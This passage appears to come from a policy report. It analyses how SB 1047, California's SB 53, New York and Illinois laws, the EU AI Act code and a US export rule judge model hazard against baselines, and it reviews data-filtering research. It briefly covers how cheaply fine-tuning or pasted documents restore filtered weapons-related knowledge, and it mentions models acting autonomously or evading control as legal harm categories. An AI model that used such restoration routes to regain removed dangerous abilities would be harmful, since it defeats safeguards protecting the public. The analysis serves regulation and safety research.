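The appeal to sensible courts is also weak because a court would interpret the clause after a disaster, while a developer had to interpret it earlier, when deciding which duties applied to its model. In April the test for escaping those duties was whether the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. A cautious lawyer would probably have advised a company to assume the broad reading, so the wording could have raised costs even if no judge adopted it. Greenblatt feared that enforcement might be far more restrictive than the drafters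 intended, or that developers might get away with poor testing.

### The limited duty exemption

The bill also used comparison to clear safe models. Under the March version, developers had to determine before training a model whether they could make a "positive safety determination" about it. In April the California Legislature renamed this the "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. A developer without the exemption could still train its model, but had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and follow a written safety protocol, among other duties.

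A developer could claim the exemption before training a model if it expected the model to do worse than a reference model on all relevant benchmarks and to have no greater general capability. The reference model had to be either one outside the bill's scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or one that already had the exemption. If no such model existed, the developer could train its model under the full set of duties, test it, and then claim the exemption. In both cases, the developer had to allow a safety margin and consider what others might do to the model after training.

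Greenblatt expected these exemptions to be common. He thought the next generation of models, such as GPT-5, would probably pass the threshold of 10^26 operations without having hazardous capabilities. A few leading companies would have to show that their models were safe without relying on a comparison, and developers of weaker models could then cite those models. The requirement that a model do worse on *all* benchmarks might have made exemptions harder to get, since scores vary by chance and a weaker model can score higher on a single test. Greenblatt suggested relaxing this requirement.

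In the invented example, Ledger's developer would do the testing and Docket's developer would rely on the result, provided Docket was very slightly worse than Ledger. But an exemption required the absence of a hazardous capability, and under the April text that still meant a comparison with having no covered models available. Ledger would have failed its tests against the 2% baseline. The exemption could extend an existing finding of safety to weaker models, but it did not make the first finding easier to obtain.

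Under the bill, the developer itself made that first judgement. It sent a certification to the Frontier Model Division, a state office the bill would have created, and a knowingly false statement would have been perjury. An honest mistake in a claim made before training was not a violation if the developer reported the mistake within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until the developer met the full duties. That remedy suits a closed model whose flaws are found quickly, but it would do little about a flaw found a year later in an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

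Developers could also have used one mistaken exemption to justify others. Greenblatt asked what would happen if one company obtained an exemption, a second relied on it for a weaker model, and a court then threw out the first. The bill partly addressed this by treating an exemption as unreasonable if the developer had ignored a foreseeable risk or weakness in testing. A problem was foreseeable if, for instance, the developer of a comparable model had already identified it. The second company would therefore have had trouble defending its exemption if the flaw was already known when it released its model. If nobody had noticed the flaw, the company might have escaped a penalty, but its model would have been just as dangerous.

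### The amendments of June 5

On June 5 the California Legislature changed the comparison much as Mowshowitz had suggested. The harm now had to be significantly more difficult to cause without access to "a covered model that does not ...", so exempt models became part of the baseline. In the example, once Ledger had an exemption, Docket and Breaker would be compared against a baseline of 4%.

Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (2024) credits Foster with noticing the effect of this change and welcomes it as an answer to his own concern. Its description of the new baseline as what someone could do with anything short of the state of the art is not quite right, because the baseline would exclude every model with hazardous capabilities, including those well behind the best.

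The amendment also wrote the circularity of Mowshowitz's proposal into the bill. Whether a model had a hazardous capability depended on which other models qualified for an exemption, which in turn depended on whether those models had a hazardous capability. Mowshowitz's phrase "known to be safe" at least implied that somebody had already judged the reference model. The June text depended on whether a model *qualified*, so it was consistent with Ledger and Docket both being exempt and also with both being hazardous.

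Another change made the same day raised the baseline less visibly. The California Legislature deleted the rule that covered smaller models if they performed as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. It also required that a covered model's computing power would have cost more than $100 million at market prices. Mowshowitz strongly objected. He expected the price of 10^26 operations to fall below $100 million as early as that year, after which the amount of computing needed for a model to be covered would keep rising. Models outside the bill were part of the baseline and would become steadily more capable, so a covered model would have had to help attackers more each year to count as hazardous.

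The June text also addressed another way the bill could catch a safe model. The original developer was responsible for "derivative" models that others built from its own, and the April text set no limit on how much training they could add. A company that published a harmless model might have been responsible for a dangerous one that someone else built from it at far greater expense. After June 5, a model no longer counted as derivative if the further training used more than 25% of the original computing power.

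### The exemption disappears

The exemption lasted only a few more weeks. In its analysis for a June 18 hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing it for two reasons. First, the committee found it confusing to ask developers to judge a model that did not yet exist. It quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which called the rule a "catch-22" because a company could not test a model without training it, and could not train it without the exemption. The Chamber had misread the bill, since the exemption was optional and a developer could also claim it after training. Second, the committee reasoned that the bill assumed models above a certain size are inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them completely.

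That reason is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same analysis, where the Assembly Committee accepts that models trained with 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless". Its solution was to let the Frontier Model Division adjust the threshold by regulation from 2027. This could have exempted a whole class of harmless models, but not an individual harmless model trained with as many operations as dangerous ones.

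Greenblatt objected that removing the exemption would probably make compliance notably more expensive without improving safety. A developer could still argue that its model was too weak to be dangerous, but it would first have to prepare a safety protocol and assess the model's risks. Costs would rise most for companies behind the leaders, because they could no longer rely on a stronger model that someone else had already shown to be safe. Greenblatt became less certain that the bill was good, but still thought it would probably do more good than harm.

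The criticism seems fair for weaker copies of well-tested models. But removing the exemption also ended the circular definition and the risk that one company's mistake would excuse several others.

### From "hazardous capability" to "critical harm"

The Assembly Committee also dropped the comparison. Instead of hazardous capabilities, the bill would now refer to the risk that a model might cause or enable a "critical harm", a term for a revised list of the same four kinds of disaster. The committee objected that the old clause excused too much. Under that clause, it said, the bill might not cover an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, because the robot's creator could just as easily have picked up a knife.

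One stabbing spree would probably not have reached the bill's thresholds, but the example shows a flaw in the April text, which applied the same comparison whether a model advised a person or did the damage by itself. It makes sense to ask whether a person could have managed without a model's advice, but the fact that a human could have done the same damage doesn't excuse a model that does it by itself.

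Wiener and the bill's sponsors told the committee that they had meant the clause to cover information that a model provides but that people could easily find elsewhere, such as online. The new text therefore excluded harms resulting from information a model provided if that information was "otherwise publicly accessible". The Assembly Committee called this solution imperfect. It would in effect give AI developers some of the protection that a federal law, Section 230, gives to websites. It also did not address information that had reached the internet from another advanced model, so harms from one covered model could have been excluded because an earlier one had already made the same information public.

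The version that the California Legislature passed at the end of August dealt with the problem of other models more carefully. It excluded information only if it was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person from sources other than a covered model". A fact found only in an obscure archive might not qualify, nor would an answer available only from a rival's covered model. Smaller models still counted as other sources. The bill had returned to the April baseline of a world without covered models, but applied it only to information and not to everything a model could do. It remained unclear how to treat a web page that reprinted a covered model's answer.

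For everything else, the test was whether a model had "caused or materially enabled" the harm. A developer had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of doing so, and could not release a model if such a risk remained. The bill's definitions did not explain "materially enabled", so the phrase left the same kind of uncertainty as "significantly more difficult".

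Several other changes in the August text bear on Mowshowitz's objections:

- A cyberattack counted only if a model carried it out or gave "precise instructions" for it. Help with the attackers' email would not have been enough.
- If a covered model was combined with other software, including other models, its developer was not responsible unless the covered model had materially contributed to the software's ability to cause or enable the harm. This covers Foster's case of a safe model combined with an unsafe one.
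- Harms did not count if the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled them.

This made the productivity objection much weaker, at least for cyberattacks. For weapons, the bill still relied on the word "materially" to distinguish help with a pathogen from incidental help such as doing payroll.

The August text treated substitution differently. It had no baseline of safe models, so Docket's developer could not have defended itself by showing that Ledger would have done the same work. It would have had to argue that office help was not a material contribution to the attack. A developer whose model was as dangerous as Breaker might have invoked the last exclusion in the list by claiming that its release had enabled nothing because Breaker was already available. The text did not clearly rule out this argument. But "materially enabled" more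 naturally describes what a model contributed to an attack than what would have happened without it, and a court could have held both developers responsible on that reading.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, and CalMatters' tracking page, *SB 1047* (2024), lists it as failed. California passed a narrower law, SB 53, the following year. No court had to decide what SB 1047 meant by "significantly more difficult" or "materially enabled".

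## General productivity gains and help with a specific harm

A tool that saves time or money helps with all kinds of projects, including criminal ones. If a model were hazardous whenever it raised somebody's chance of causing a disaster, spreadsheets and cheap electricity would be hazardous too. A rule based on uplift must therefore distinguish general productivity gains from hazard-specific help, meaning help with a step particular to causing the harm.

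### The payroll case

Suppose that, in the payroll example from Mowshowitz's *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* (2024), the model saves the company $60,000 a year, and the company spends the money on an engineer who raises its chance of building a nuclear bomb from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. A second model does no office work but explains a difficult step in the bomb's design, which also raises the chance from 1 to 2 in 1,000, so the two models give the same uplift.

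Few people would treat the payroll model and the explanation of the design step alike. The payroll model helped only by saving money, and a tax refund or a cheaper lease would have helped just as much. Its other customers save money too, and nearly all of them spend it on something harmless. If a regulator withdrew the model, everyone would lose those savings, but the bomb-makers could still find $60,000 by cutting another cost. The explanation of the design step has few innocent uses, and the bomb-makers may have no other way to get it.

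Besides excusing general productivity gains, Mowshowitz suggested two other clarifications to the bill. One would have limited its final category of harm to damage that is acute and concentrated, which would exclude occasional medical mistakes from sharing mostly useful information. The other would have said that general abilities, such as help with sorting email, can't be hazardous if they do more good than harm. This second test works for email but is risky for subjects like virology, which probably also does more good than harm, since people use it to make vaccines, but is one of the things regulators worry about most.

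### Four tests

The reasons for excusing the payroll model suggest four tests, all of which clear it. They disagree about harder cases.

The **directness** test is whether the model helped with a step specific to the harm. It gives a sensible result for another of Quintin Pope's examples, in which a model writes innocuous emails and fraudsters attach malware to them. People write emails for all sorts of reasons, so writing them doesn't count against the model, but writing the malware would. However, the hardest step in a harmful project may be an ordinary one. Suppose a novice has instructions for growing a dangerous virus but keeps contaminating his cell cultures. A model that coaches him in sterile technique gives him the same help it would give any biology student, so under this test the coaching doesn't count against the model, even though it removed the only obstacle stopping him.

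The **substitution** test is whether ordinary software or staff would have done the work anyway. If a $5,000 payroll program would have saved the company $55,000, only the last $5,000 of the saving is due to the model, which would not pay for an engineer. The test goes wrong when somebody could do the work but wouldn't. A group that wants to make a poison could in theory hire a chemist, but most chemists would refuse and some would call the police. A model that does the chemist's work looks replaceable only if we assume that a chemist would agree to help.

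The **disproportion** test compares the gain in harmful output with the gain in comparable legitimate output. Suppose a model makes vaccine researchers 10% more likely to succeed at a laboratory task, but makes people three times as likely to succeed at a similar task that produces a weapon. The model evidently gives the second group more than general help with lab work, so it fails the test. If a coding model instead doubles the output of every programmer, including hackers, legitimate and harmful output rise in the same proportion. That model passes, although there may now be twice as many attacks. Better defenses might offset the increase, but equal percentages don't guarantee that they will. The result also depends on which legitimate work counts as comparable, because hackers may gain more than web designers but less than security staff.

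The test of **scale** is whether the general gain is so large that it changes who can attempt the harm. If an attack takes 20 skilled people a year, few groups can try it. A model that does all of that work for one person opens the attack to anyone with a grudge, even if every task is routine. The test of directness would miss this hazard. But the test of scale would also count some of the most useful inventions as hazardous. The personal computer let one person do typesetting and bookkeeping that had once taken an office, and though this must have helped some forgers, few people would call the computer a hazardous product.

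The tests also need different evidence. An evaluator can judge directness by reading what the model wrote, and substitution by checking what else is for sale. Testing for disproportion takes two experiments, one with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task and one with an ordinary task of similar difficulty. Testing for scale requires a forecast of who would attempt the harm if it took fewer people. It makes sense to use directness and substitution for everyday cases like payroll, and to keep the scale test for models whose general abilities are far beyond those of earlier tools. A model that fails only the scale test is the hardest to regulate, because there is no particular kind of help to remove.

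### Removing dangerous knowledge from a model

If dangerous abilities can be separated from general ones, a developer can avoid much of this difficulty by building a model with only the general ones. In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines, which had recently released two open-weight models, argued in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that this may sometimes be possible. The company hypothesized that some dangerous abilities do not appear by themselves as a model becomes more intelligent, though it said people commonly assume they do. Much of biology rests on particular experimental findings, such as which reagents and conditions work, and a model learns these from particular documents instead of reasoning them out. A developer could therefore leave those documents out of the training data. Thinking Machines reported no experiment of its own and called this an open research question, but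 other groups have tested the idea.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stricter filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. They then tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The models did no better than chance when they could not compare the possible answers side by side. The researchers saw no overall loss of ability outside biology.

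An experiment at Anthropic had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's pretraining data. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Scores for code, prose and general knowledge did not fall significantly. With a more aggressive filter, the main side effect was weaker performance in ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the dangerous material.

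More precise filtering may reduce that loss. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the neighboring subject of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were removed. The model also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

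In effect, these studies apply the disproportion test in reverse, by checking whether a filter lowers dangerous scores more than legitimate ones. Averages can mislead here too. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. One task was to predict how mutations affect a protein. As the unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, they got better at this for both viral and non-viral proteins. Models trained without viral proteins made 99% of the same improvement on non-viral proteins but only 36% on viral ones, with a margin of error from 13% to 60%. In the largest model, however, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, were the only family with a statistically clear loss, and the influenza family had almost none. A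 developer who reported only the average would give the impression that filtering had made the model worse at predicting influenza mutations, when it had hardly done so.

### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further on the missing material. In 2024 Mowshowitz warned developers of such models not to rely on leaving out a compact set of data, and later experiments partly support him. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of biology text, whereas attackers could undo earlier defenses within several hundred steps. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that such a run costs only about $50. Fully restoring their own largest model's ability to predict viral sequences took $47 to $79 of computing.

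These prices apply only if the attacker already has suitable data. Viral protein sequences are easy to find in public databases, so filtering them out adds little protection. Practical knowledge about weapons may be much harder to collect. O'Brien and colleagues note that even the fairly harmless documents and questions they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000. A filter on an open-weight model therefore protects most when the documents it removes are hard to find elsewhere.

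An attacker can also skip the training and paste a document into the conversation. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered well when they had a passage containing the answer. The researchers point out that anyone who can find the passage could read it without a model, so the uplift is probably limited then. This argument is convincing when the attacker needs one fact, but less so when the attacker has 50 technical papers and needs an explanation of how they fit together.

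Nick Moran, another critic of SB 1047, argued that holding a developer responsible for knowledge someone else adds to its model is like forbidding the sale of blank books. In his example, a developer trains a model without teaching it chemistry, and a user then fine-tunes it on chemical weapons manuals. Mowshowitz replied that the question is whether the fine-tuned model helps substantially more than the manuals alone. If it does, and the fine-tuning was cheap, the original developer has made the attack easier. If the fine-tuning cost about as much as the original training, the model is like a blank book. This reply rightly includes the manuals in the baseline, because the attacker had them before using the model.

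Thinking Machines raises a different worry, that a capable model may use reasoning to recover what the filter removed. Experiments so far show no sign of this. In both the medical and the protein studies, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion parameters. But these are small models that can do little reasoning, so the trend may not continue in the most capable ones.

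### Why hacking is harder to separate

Like biology, computer security includes some facts that most people never need, but much of hacking is understanding how a program works and noticing where it fails, which is also how programmers fix their own code. In April 2026, according to Thinking Machines, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and written working attacks without human guidance. Leaving a few thousand documents out of the training data seems unlikely to remove an ability like that from a model that is still good at programming.

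Roland and colleagues tried to isolate knowledge of cybersecurity and other sensitive subjects. Their method, GRAM, adds a small removable module to a model for each subject. When the model trains on a text about virology, for example, the virology module always learns from it, while the rest of the model learns from such texts only some of the time. Much of the virology knowledge therefore collects in the module, which the developer can delete or switch on for trusted users. The researchers built modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialized code. After a single training run, the four modules could be switched on or off in any of 16 combinations. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and the rest of the model performed nearly as well as before.

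For hacking, this result is weaker than it looks. The cybersecurity module learned from research papers, while ordinary code in languages other than Lisp stayed in the main part of the model. The researchers also measured how well the model predicted text, not whether it could break into a computer. They showed that a developer can remove much of what is written in cybersecurity papers, but not that a developer can remove the skill of finding flaws in code. They acknowledge that it may be impossible to cleanly separate two abilities that overlap substantially. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of the same research, adds that the company has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models.

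It is also hard to know how much protection filtering gives in products people already use. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have reported looking into filtering, but UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, finds that the details and effectiveness of current methods are not publicly known.

### When the productivity gain is the hazard

AI research is an exception to the idea that general productivity gains are harmless. If AI systems make AI research much faster, dangerous abilities of every kind may arrive before anyone has prepared safeguards against them. The research consists of writing code, running experiments and reading papers, and none of these tasks is specific to a harm. A model that helped with all of them would therefore pass if judged on directness, so only the scale test addresses the danger.

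Some developers therefore set a threshold for the speed of research itself. Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. In the 2025 version of its safety policy, the baseline was the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024, so the company would reach the threshold if one year brought two years' worth of progress at that rate. Anthropic measured progress by "effective" computing power, which counts improvements in algorithms as well as extra computing. Because this baseline is fixed in the past, it doesn't rise as AI becomes a normal part of research.

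Helping researchers write code faster does not necessarily speed up their research by the same factor. Suppose a project takes 12 months, of which the staff spend six writing code and six waiting for experiments to finish on a limited number of chips. A model that lets them write code four times as fast cuts the coding time to one and a half months. The project then takes seven and a half months, so it goes 1.6 times as fast. Even if the model wrote all the code instantly, the project would take six months, and the pace would only double. A survey in which employees report writing code four times as fast would therefore not show that a company had crossed a twofold threshold for the pace of research.

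Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI assistance, such as more chips or more staff. To find out how much of an acceleration comes from AI, a developer has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe directly. Trials in which staff do some tasks with AI and others without it can measure the time saved on those tasks, but not the effect on a year of research, where staff may spend the saved time on experiments that nobody would otherwise have tried.

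A legal exemption for general productivity gains, like the one Mowshowitz proposed for payroll and email, could accidentally exempt this danger too. The law would need to exclude AI research from the exemption or set a separate threshold for it.

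## How later laws treat what is available elsewhere

The year after SB 1047 failed, California passed a narrower law, and New York and Illinois later copied its main definition. All three laws compare the information a model provides with what people could learn from other sources, but they do not count other AI models as sources. Other models matter much more under the European Union's AI Act, which puts extra duties on the developers of the most advanced models. They also mattered in a US export rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced.

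### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. It covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Its central term is "catastrophic risk". Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), this is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

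- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk does not count if it comes from information that the public can get "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks.

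If a model explains how a certain poison affects the body, and a textbook in any university library has the same explanation, the exclusion applies and the model's answer doesn't count as creating a catastrophic risk. The exclusion doesn't apply if the only other source is a rival's open-weight model, even though anyone can download that model for free.

SB 53's baseline is stricter than the one in the final version of SB 1047, which still allowed smaller models as alternative sources. SB 53 sets no minimum size for a foundation model, so its baseline excludes small and old ones too. The result is close to a no-AI baseline, although a narrow tool that only predicts protein shapes might still count as a source. Like SB 1047, SB 53 leaves open how to treat a web page that reprints a model's answer. As such pages multiply, developers will be able to argue that a growing amount of dangerous information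 is publicly accessible.

The words "substantially similar form" limit that argument. If a model combines 50 scattered papers into a working plan, the plan isn't public even though each fact in it may be. The same is true when a novice describes what went wrong with his cell culture and the model diagnoses the problem. A textbook lists common causes of contamination, but not which one affected his culture. Much of what a model adds for an unskilled attacker is help of this kind, which the exclusion probably doesn't cover.

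SB 53 is looser in another respect, because it drops SB 1047's condition that an ordinary person could reasonably get the information. A method that appears only in an obscure foreign archive may therefore count as public. If a model repeats that method to an attacker who would never have found the archive, the law may disregard the uplift the attacker gets.

The exclusion also covers only information. If a model carries out a cyberattack by itself, its developer can't claim the exclusion by arguing that a human hacker or another model could have done the same. This avoids the flaw in an early version of SB 1047 that the Assembly Committee illustrated with its example of a stabbing robot.

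A developer might still argue that its release didn't "contribute" anything because attackers would have used another company's model. The text doesn't expressly forbid this argument. But the Legislature wrote one exception for help available elsewhere and deliberately excluded help from foundation models, so a court would have little reason to allow the same comparison under the word "contribute".

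### Which models SB 53 would catch

Ledger, the office assistant in the earlier example, would be a frontier model under SB 53, so its developer would have to complete paperwork. But handling an attacker's email is not expert-level assistance with a weapon, and general productivity gains would rarely amount to a catastrophic risk. The law also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion covers Foster's case of a safe model combined with a dangerous one.

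Breaker, which finds weaknesses in the systems that control power grids, might also fall outside SB 53. The law counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it would not cover an attack in which skilled criminals directed Breaker at every step, however much easier Breaker had made the attack. The last version of SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for such an attack. The gap comes from SB 53's oversight requirement, so changing the baseline would not close it.

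Misjudging a model also has milder consequences than it would have had under SB 1047, because SB 53 doesn't forbid any release. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million has to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Frontier developers with less revenue have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses. They don't have to publish a risk assessment, even for a model as dangerous as any on the market.

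The baseline in the definition may affect large companies less than its wording suggests, because each company sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and SB 53 does not prescribe the comparison to use in testing for them. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that announced its model posed no catastrophic risk because three rivals' models could do the same things would be relying on a comparison that the definition doesn't allow. Courts seem most likely to consider the baseline in a case about such a statement.

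The law's scope may also change. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of "frontier model" so that it applies to models at the frontier. If the Legislature raised the computing threshold in response, some models would no longer be covered even though they were no safer than before. The Legislature seems to have recognized this problem. In its findings, it refers to not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but also acknowledges that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be needed.

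### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models, in December 2025 and a substantial rewrite of it on March 27, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original used the term "critical harm", which Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damages. The rewrite replaced that term with California's "catastrophic risk".

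The amending bill printed by the New York State Senate (2026) repeats California's exclusion for public information word for word. New York therefore compares a model's answers with public information and not with other models, and the verdicts on Ledger and Breaker are the same as in California. New York differs mainly in supervision. It created an office within its Department of Financial Services to carry out the law, and it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. From 2028 the office must report every year and recommend any changes to the law. Because it will see risk summaries from several developers, it will be well placed to notice if they use different baselines.

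Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts as the third state law built on the same template. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats the exclusion. It also requires large developers to commission a yearly audit from an independent third party, starting in January 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any material departure from the law's requirements, which include following the developer's own framework.

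An audit of this kind checks whether a company did what it promised, so an auditor could find nothing wrong with a company that faithfully applied a framework with a generous baseline. Still, someone outside the company will have read the full assessment, and the company must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report.

Because the three states use the same words, a developer can write one risk assessment for all of them. That could change if courts in one state read "publicly accessible" more broadly than courts in another.

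### The EU AI Act and a model that stands still

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk". They must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

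This resembles the closed-frontier baseline, but the comparison has the opposite effect. Developers who argue from marginal risk say that a model that only equals its best rival adds little risk and so needs less protection. Under EU law, equaling the best rival brings the model into the regulated class, so if two companies have equally dangerous frontier models, neither can avoid regulation by citing the other's.

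A model can leave the class, however, when other models surpass it. Suppose a model called Tern matched the best models when it came out in 2025, after training with 4 × 10^25 operations. On the laboratory task in the Heron example, 30% of volunteers succeed with Tern, the same as with Heron, against 10% with a search engine. Two years later, the best models raise the success rate to 60%, while Tern's remains 30%. Tern no longer matches the most advanced models, so it has lost its "high-impact capabilities" under the definition, although it still triples the success rate compared with a search engine. If the new leaders have strong safeguards and Tern's are weak, attackers may even prefer Tern.

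The Act has a second rule that covers Tern for longer. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The amount of computing that went into Tern is fixed, and the threshold stays the same unless the European Commission changes it. Tern's provider can argue that the model nevertheless poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 to keep up with the industry, the presumption would stop applying to Tern without anyone having to show that Tern was safe.

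The Act does not specify how far a model must fall behind before it leaves the class. Under a strict reading, the class would include only the one or two best models at any moment. That would be strange for a law about risks to the public, and the drafters seem to have used the fixed threshold to avoid it.

Europe's rules for high-impact models could easily cover a safe general-purpose model. Ledger would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities because of its training compute alone, and its provider would have to persuade the Commission otherwise. The rules might not cover Breaker if its training took fewer than 10^25 operations and its general abilities were mediocre. The Commission can designate such a model if it judges the capabilities or impact to be equivalent to those of the leading models, but only after someone has noticed it.

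### "Similarly safe or safer" models

A company can show that it meets these duties by following a voluntary code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the code's rules on safety and security. According to the European Commission, these rules concern only the few providers whose models fall in the systemic-risk class.

The code lets a company do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the company can skip the independent external evaluation the code otherwise requires. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the company need not publish summaries of its safety framework and model report. The company makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model could qualify on cyberattack risk but not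 on biological weapons risk.

The reference model must meet three conditions. First, it must either have gone through the code's full assessment process and been found to have acceptable risks, or have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025. Second, the company must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards to make a meaningful comparison. The code assumes that a company knows enough about its own models, and about other models if it has all the necessary information, including the weights. Third, there must be no other good reason to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

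The new model then has to score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any difference between the two models that would increase the risk. It must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge.

This is close to what Mowshowitz proposed for SB 1047, but his version was circular. The code avoids that problem because the first reference model can qualify through a full assessment, without being compared with another model. In the earlier example, Ledger would go through the full process, and Docket, its equal, could then take the shorter route.

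Docket's developer would have to know Ledger well, though, and Ledger belongs to another company. If Ledger is closed, that company is unlikely to hand over the weights. Companies will therefore mostly compare new models with their own earlier ones. So the shortcut is less useful to small developers than the exemption in SB 1047 would have been, but it keeps a company from citing a rival's model that it has never been able to examine.

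The rule for older models is weaker. A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment, as long as nobody has good reason to consider its risks unacceptable. If its developer tested it badly and missed a dangerous ability, there may be no such reason on record, and a new model with the same ability would pass the comparison.

The code handles mistakes discovered later better than SB 1047, whose exemptions had no clear equivalent to the code's grace period. If a reference model loses its status, companies that relied on it have six months to find another or do the work they had left out. The code also offers some protection against a series of small increases in hazard. On the most natural reading, a model that was excused from the full assessment can't be the reference for the next one.

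These rules are unlikely to burden a safe model much, since the worst outcome is a full evaluation it didn't need. A dangerous model could go undetected if, for example, the benchmarks tested written knowledge but the model's advance was in guiding people through laboratory work.

### Protecting a model weaker than the best open one

The code by Samwald and colleagues makes a different comparison for security against theft. It requires companies to protect their models' weights, but exempts any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. Someone who can download a better model for free has little reason to steal a weaker one.

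For the lighter evaluation, a company has to find a model with acceptable risks, but for security it can cite even the most dangerous open-weight model in the world. The difference is reasonable because the two rules have different purposes. An evaluation is meant to establish whether a model's risk is acceptable, and the existence of another dangerous model doesn't show that it is. Security is meant to keep attackers from getting something they don't already have, so the right baseline is what they already have.

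The exemption's weak point is the word "inferior". Suppose a closed model is worse than the best open one at mathematics, programming and general knowledge, but better at fixing failed virus experiments, the ability that would do the most harm if the model were stolen. A company that went by an overall ranking could call this model inferior and leave it unprotected. A sensible company would compare the two models on each dangerous ability separately and claim the exemption only if its own model were behind on all of them.

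The exemption also covers more models as open models improve. If a developer publishes weights better than anything most companies have, the commitment no longer requires those companies to protect their weaker models, though they may still want to for commercial reasons. Thefts of those models would add little to what attackers could already do, provided the published model was better at everything dangerous. But the exemption does not address the harm that the published model itself makes possible.

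### The US export rule of January 2025

A week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule on exports of advanced AI chips and models. The rule created a new control on the weights of advanced closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS reasoned that such models could help non-experts make weapons, among other dangers. Open-weight models were exempt, as Akin noted in *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*.

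The rule reportedly also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. The logic would have been the same as for theft under the European code, since refusing to sell a model abroad achieves little if the customer can download a better one. US export law has a more general procedure for goods that foreign buyers can get elsewhere, but an exception like this would not have needed a separate proceeding for each model.

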